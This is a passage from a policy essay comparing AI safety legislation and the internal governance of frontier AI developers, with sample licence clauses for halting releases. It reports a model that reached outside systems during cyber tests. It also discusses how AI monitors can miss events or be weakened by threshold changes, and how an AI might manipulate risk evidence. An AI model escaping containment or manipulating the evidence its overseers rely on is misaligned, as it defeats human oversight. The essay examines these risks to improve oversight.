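The bill's "safe enough" test requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and likelihood of each. This would add an outcome standard (level 1) that is much harder to judge than whether a safety team has enough staff. A verifier might have good evidence about a developer's governance and still have little idea how to weigh the benefits of medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

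Anthropic's draft bill also does not require a licence, and it leaves a federal judge to decide whether to halt a model. This outside check would come only after officials had noticed a problem and built a case. A person inside the company with authority to stop a release could act much earlier.

A Senate draft would instead rely on a duty of care. Such a duty normally requires a company to take reasonable precautions but lets it choose them, so it belongs near level 1. It could still influence structure indirectly, because courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. If all six signatories of the White House accord set up board committees, a developer without one might have to explain why to a jury.

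The Ban Superintelligence Act, as its title indicates, concerns whether companies may build superintelligence at all. If a system is illegal, it doesn't matter who inside the company approves it. A ban would still leave open who should approve models below the legal limit, and someone in the company would have to judge whether a new model was approaching that limit.

Among current federal proposals, Representative Jayapal's charter framework remains the clearest example of licensing developers and prescribing their internal posts together.

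### Who can stop a release

| Instrument | What it requires inside the company | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, basic requirements | Clear responsibilities for four tasks, with adequate resources | 2 and 3 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet binding duties |
| EU code, optional structure | Board committee, separate risk executive, head of assurance | 4 and 5 | One way to satisfy the code |
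| California SB 53 | "Internal governance practices"; an anonymous reporting channel | 2 and 3 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | California's template in more detail; responsible contacts | 2 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governance practices; an auditor assesses the "empowerment" of senior staff | 2, with an audit of level 3 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
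| White House accord | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | 2, 3, 3 and 5 | Signed but unenforceable |
| FRONTIER Act | "Internal governance practices", with minimum requirements to follow | 2, possibly higher later | Bill |

Most of these laws and proposals require a company to have a process for governing risk, and most involve an outsider checking its work. None of the clauses in the table expressly gives anyone inside the company authority to stop a release, whereas American drug rules give that authority to a manufacturer's quality unit.

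The other protections for reviewers are nearly as rare. The European code covers resources, and California forbids retaliation against someone who reports a danger or a breach. But the organisational clauses don't require a company to explain why it dismissed its head of safety, fill the post within a set time or give notice before merging its safety and product teams. Unlike an airline that loses its Director of Safety, a frontier developer in California could lose its head of safety without reporting the vacancy to the state, unless it had promised in its own framework to report it.

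Legislators may have left these matters out because they wanted transparency first. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it intended to create more transparency, and it expected that smaller developers might need further legislation later. Lawmakers should also be able to learn from published frameworks how companies organise safety work before deciding whether to prescribe any of it. Starting with transparency is sensible for a young industry, provided the frameworks are specific enough to learn from and don't merely assure readers that governance is robust.

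### What the next Congress could change

If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again. They could then add a sentence or two about authority and independence to the list of what a framework must cover.

The new Congress could also write the White House accord into law, which the signatories suggested might make sense. American AI law, which now requires unspecified governance practices, would then require a particular board committee. Companies that have already signed would find that hard to oppose. But if Congress copied the accord's wording unchanged, the law would require the internal team to be "empowered" without specifying what it could do.

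A federal law could also replace the state laws. DLA Piper regards the three states' similar requirements as an emerging national standard in the absence of a federal statute. If Congress overrode them in 2027, developers might never face the audits due in Illinois in 2028, and the country would lose its first chance to see how an auditor interprets "empowerment". SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but not in place of its governance rules.

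Any federal replacement would take time. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its present form and the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the government would have until 28 December to issue its minimum requirements. Existing large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors, six months after the Illinois audit requirement begins.

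## Whether one structure could fit frontier AI developers

A single licence condition on how developers are organised would have to work at Anthropic, which is a stand-alone AI laboratory; Google DeepMind, which is one unit of a much larger company; and xAI, which Elon Musk controls. All three have published safety documents, but outsiders can learn much more about who could stop a release at some of these companies than at others.

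### How far the comparison with older industries holds

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) treat nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, because an accident in either industry could cost more than the industry could pay. They compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes control. But they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear, which makes it hard to write staffing rules. NuScale could defend a smaller control-room crew because engineers knew what its operators would have to do in an accident, whereas nobody has a comparable list of tasks for staff dealing with an AI system that hides what it is doing.

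Writers also disagree about how much to borrow from older industries. According to Kierans and colleagues, some would transfer those industries' control structures with only minor changes, which could include a bank's or an airline's reporting lines. Others would match each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best, and the paper's case studies fit that view better.

There are few frontier AI developers, and their products change quickly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms at the frontier. It argues that the law should cover the firm, because any technical definition of a dangerous model soon goes out of date. For example, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models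 at coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Rules for the firm can also cover work that isn't tied to a particular model, such as guarding research secrets or watching for insiders who sabotage safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports licensing developers, but they take no position on what the rules should require, so it doesn't settle whether the licence should contain an organisation chart. The pace of change is a reason to leave the chart out. Anthropic revised its safety policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about every 34 days. The American nuclear regulator took 60 days to approve the removal of Waterford's charts, which was quick. Most of Anthropic's revisions probably didn't change its organisation, but a regulator that had to approve each one at that speed would have fallen further behind every month.

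### Who can stop a release at three companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust can choose and remove some of the directors, and that this share was to grow to a majority.

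Anthropic's board and trust normally hear about a decision after the company has made it. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. This exception covers the decisions where a company is most likely to fool itself, since every developer in a race can say the others are just as dangerous.

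The officer's duties include approving decisions on development and deployment, so on a natural reading either the officer or the chief executive can refuse approval. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. Its governance section doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, who sets the officer's pay or who can dismiss the officer, and it doesn't prevent the officer from also running research. Staff can, however, report a breach to another executive, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the officer.

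According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a group at Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases, while other forums review the products built on the models. Some directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on a council that advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of more general AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a separate Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the unit.

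With so many bodies, it matters which one has the final say. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI found the governance section of the company's latest safety framework thin. The section mentions escalation procedures but doesn't explain how they work, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets different tests for training and release. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google can release it only if safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are secure enough. To continue developing the model, Google only needs the weights to be secure enough. Someone with the power to halt a release at Google might therefore have no grounds to halt a training run.

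Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company will proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the framework doesn't name who decides this. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents. The governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't give any post, committee or board the role of halting a release.

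| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum | Not named |
| Whom they answer to if they disagree | No procedure given | Escalation procedures, without details | Not described |
| What the board sees | Each Risk Report after approval, or before it in special cases | Some directors sit on an advisory council | Not described |

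OpenAI's arrangement is more explicit than any of these. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. But a board committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. The directors therefore don't need the chief executive's agreement to delay a release. This power is less useful during training, because part-time directors can't monitor a model around the clock.

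A developer's safety policy can also explain when the company would halt work without saying who gives the order. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists the conditions for halting deployment, the conditions for halting development, and accountability as separate elements. A developer could cover all three by explaining when it would stop and who oversees the policy.

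### The strongest promises are in voluntary documents

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53. The section on responsibility describes the company's practices as "managing risks across the lifecycle of our models and ongoing legal and compliance reviews". xAI describes its own practices in the same words, and most of the surrounding text matches too, even though OpenAI has a board committee that can delay a release and xAI describes no such body.

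The text may have a common source, or one company's lawyers may have borrowed from the other's. Either way, it shows that a purely functional requirement can reveal little about a firm that only has to describe its practices. Templates will probably make the documents more alike. METR (2025), for example, has published a model framework with headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture, which are the subjects of the European code's organisational commitment.

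California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law. OpenAI details its release decisions in an appendix to its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, and its compliance document refers to that appendix. Anthropic's policy is also voluntary, and the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If the power to stop a release appears only outside the framework published under the law, a chief executive who ignored it might break a promise without breaking that part of the law. A court might decide that a cross-reference makes the appendix binding, but a licence could avoid the argument by requiring the binding document itself to state the power.

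The GovAI researcher thinks the companies didn't need compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary policies, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to create one. But companies have a reason to keep the two separate. A voluntary policy can go beyond the law and change quickly as the science improves, and a developer fined for every departure from it might promise less.

### Safety teams that came and went

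OpenAI's safety organisation changed several times in 2024. In July 2023, the company had set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed Superalignment among the teams that would help its Preparedness team assess risks. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. In October, it also dissolved a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for more general AI.

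In the same year, OpenAI strengthened its board-level oversight. It announced the board's safety committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. After a 90-day review, it reorganised the committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, without Altman. The Decoder reports that the committee and the full board could delay a release. Safety therefore appeared to gain influence on the board that year while losing it in the research teams, so judging OpenAI by either alone would have been misleading.

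By 2026, OpenAI's compliance document listed the Safety Advisory Group, a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to it. The Preparedness function had therefore lasted through two and a half years of reorganisation. These announcements give only a minimum count of changes, because a company can move a few researchers to another manager without announcing it.

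A change-control duty like Britain's for nuclear sites would have applied when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. OpenAI would have had to explain in advance who would take over the work and what would happen to the computing power it had promised. The regulator might well have allowed the change, since spreading researchers among the teams that build models can help them influence those models. But it would have had a record of OpenAI's plans, which it could have compared with what OpenAI had done six months later.

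The team would have been less useful with 5% of the computing power than with the promised 20%, even if it had kept its place on the organisation chart. A licence that makes a firm record the hours it spends on safety work would also need to make it record the computing power it uses for that work.

A change-control duty that covered only posts and teams would also not have applied to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous version. But the earlier policy committed the company to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever competitors did, while the new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The Responsible Scaling Officer kept the post, but the standard the officer had to apply changed. A change-control duty therefore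 needs to cover the safety standard as well as the people who enforce it.

### After OpenAI's agents reached outside systems

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is an incident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI calls it the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's AI models. The second is early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

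OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, isolated its test systems more strictly, tightened their network access and permissions, and began preparing a new version of its framework.

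These remedies suggest that one function, keeping a model contained during testing, was missing or inadequate. They don't show that a reporting line was at fault, but remedies are weak evidence of causes. A company can announce tighter network rules within days, and it has much less reason to announce that a manager overruled an engineer who had asked for them earlier.

The pause does show that somebody at OpenAI had enough authority to stop expensive training after the incident. Whether anyone could have stopped the test beforehand is a separate matter, which neither the reasons for the pause nor the list of fixes resolves. An inspector could look for the answer in the company's records:

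- If nobody had the job of checking whether a model could get out, the function was missing.
- If somebody asked for a halt and the test continued, their authority was too weak.
- If a warning reached a manager with a deadline and went no further, the reporting line failed.

Each of these explanations would call for a different licence condition, and more than one could be true. Companies don't always promise an inquiry that would show which ones are true. OpenAI commits to finding the root cause of a safety incident but "may" hold a retrospective if needed. xAI will investigate causes and effects, and "may" hold a post-mortem to look for wider changes. A licence could require every serious incident report to state who was responsible for the failed safeguard, who had raised concerns about it and who had decided to continue. The public version could leave out names and technical details that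 would help an attacker.

### Safety work that no person does

AI systems now do some of the checking at these companies, which an organisation chart of people doesn't show. Google describes an "Alignment Critic" in its Chrome browser, an AI model that reviews the actions another AI proposes and vetoes those that don't match what the user wants. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. In both cases, software performs a task that a licence might otherwise assign to an independent reviewer.

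AI research is also becoming more automated. Kierans and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to help build the next ones, with less and less human oversight. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy also sets a threshold for much more advanced automation. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

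In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). At that pace, a model that took a safety team three months to assess would be considerably further out of date by the time the team finished, even if the team itself had not changed.

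An organisation chart that shows one reviewer with an AI monitor can also describe very different levels of protection. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of dangerous events, and the reviewer misses 10% of those they examine. If both examine every event and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, together they miss 19%, because the monitor misses 10% and the reviewer misses a tenth of the remaining 90%.

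Someone can also weaken the safety function without reassigning any staff. If the monitor flags 1,000 events a day and staff can examine only 500, raising the threshold for a flag would clear the backlog and make the team look well resourced. An inspector would need to know who can change that threshold and whether they have a release target. The monitor may also share weaknesses with the model it checks, especially if the same company trained both in the same way.

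Anthropic recognises part of this problem. At its highest threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and Anthropic recommends that the industry carefully consider whether an AI has manipulated the evidence. A nuclear baseline lists the people on whom safety depends. A developer's version would also have to list the AI systems that perform safety work, who controls each one, and what happens if it fails. Otherwise, a change-control duty that applied when a junior analyst was transferred would not apply when the developer replaced the AI monitor that reads every log.

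### One licence condition in three versions

The power to halt a training run or a release is a good test case for the competing approaches, because every developer needs it and none of the American or European rules expressly assigns it to anyone. The clauses below are illustrative.

| Version | The clause |
|---|---|
| Functional | "The licensee shall make and implement adequate arrangements for halting any training run or release whose risks it has not shown to be acceptable, and shall record each request to halt and its outcome." |
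| Mixed | As the functional version, and: "Anyone monitoring a training run may stop it at once. Only a named person may allow it to restart, or allow a release. That person shall gain nothing from the run or release, shall see all test results and alerts, and may be overruled only by the board, in writing, with a copy to the regulator within two days. A named executive shall answer for that person's resources. The licensee shall give 20 working days' notice before changing who sets that person's pay, appraisal or budget, or replacing an AI system on which they rely." |
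| Prescribed | "The licensee shall employ a full-time Chief Safety Officer, who alone may allow a release or the restart of a halted training run. The officer shall report to a safety committee of the board and direct a Safety Department of at least 20 staff. The licensee shall not change this structure without the regulator's approval." |

The mixed clause makes stopping easier than restarting. A model that is accessing outside systems may do damage within minutes, so the person watching it shouldn't have to find an executive before stopping it. The decision to release a model can usually wait for a meeting. Norwegian safety representatives and American offshore workers already have a similar right to stop dangerous work.

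| | Functional | Mixed | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its present procedure would probably pass | The officer would need a clear power to refuse alone, and only the board could overrule it | The officer's post would need a new title, department and reporting line; the trust has no role |
| Google DeepMind | The launch forum covers releases; halting training on safety grounds needs more | One person would need the final say, with no launch targets | A committee of Alphabet's board would oversee one unit's safety officer |
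| xAI | It would have to decide who halts, but could choose its owner | Someone who gains nothing from a release would have to decide | It would need a new post, department and committee |

The mixed clause would mainly settle matters that Anthropic's policy leaves open. The prescribed clause would require more of the company and might achieve less. Anthropic would have to rebuild its arrangements around a board committee, although it already has a trust whose members have no financial stake. A regulator could accept the trust under an equivalence clause, but with only a handful of developers to license, it might soon have to write a separate exception for most of them.

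At Google, it is unclear which board the clause means. If Google DeepMind held the licence, a board for that unit might be full of Google executives. If Alphabet held it, the directors would be independent of the unit but would also oversee advertising, cloud computing and much else. The mixed clause has the same weakness, because it relies on the board to settle disputes. It would work better if the licence specified the ultimate parent company's board and let that board delegate only to non-executive directors.

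An owner who controls a company can often replace its directors, so no internal arrangement can fully protect a safety officer from that owner. This weakens both the prescribed committee and the appeal to the board in the mixed clause. xAI, for example, could appoint an excellent safety officer, and its owner could then appoint a board that always overruled that officer. The duty to send the regulator each written decision is more useful here, because the owner can't choose who reads it. But the duty wouldn't stop a release unless the regulator had its own power to intervene.

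### Moving the safety team under the head of product

Suppose a developer has 30 safety staff who report to the chief executive. Ten run dangerous-capability tests, 19 build safeguards such as filters, and one decides whether a release can go ahead. The company proposes to move all of them under the head of product, whose bonus depends on shipping models on time.

The functional clause would allow this. The company would still have arrangements for halting a release, and its records might look the same for months. If a company with one major release every 110 days made the move the day after a quarterly inspection, the chance of a major release before the next inspection would be about four in five. By then the test team might have learned which results the new boss preferred. Adding change control to the clause would give the regulator notice, but the company could still argue that the new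 arrangement was adequate.

Under the mixed clause, the company would have to notify the regulator before the head of product took over the decision-maker's pay, appraisal or budget. The change would break the clause if it gave the decision-maker a reason to favour a release. The company could still move the 19 people who build safeguards. That might be a good idea, since filters work better when their designers know how the product works.

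But the company could leave the decision-maker where they are and move the ten testers. The mixed clause entitles the decision-maker to see every result, but it doesn't protect the people who choose the tests. A tester who wants a good bonus from the head of product could honestly report every result and still choose easier tests. The prescribed clause would prevent the move, because the testers belong to a department whose structure the company can't change alone. To give the same protection, the mixed clause would have to extend its rules on pay and appraisal to anyone who produces evidence for the decision. That would bring it closer to prescribing a department, though the company could still decide where to place the testers.

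The prescribed clause would also prevent the useful move of the 19. If approval took 60 days and the company wanted to reorganise its safety work twice a year, it would spend about a third of each year waiting. Under the mixed clause, four weeks' notice for each reorganisation would take up about 15% of the year. Even then, the company would need to give notice only if the changes affected the people or systems the clause protects.

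A department of 20 people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, but mistaken halts could cost more. If idle chips cost $3 million a day, three unnecessary two-day halts a year would cost the company $18 million. Any version of the clause could lead to such losses if people used it.
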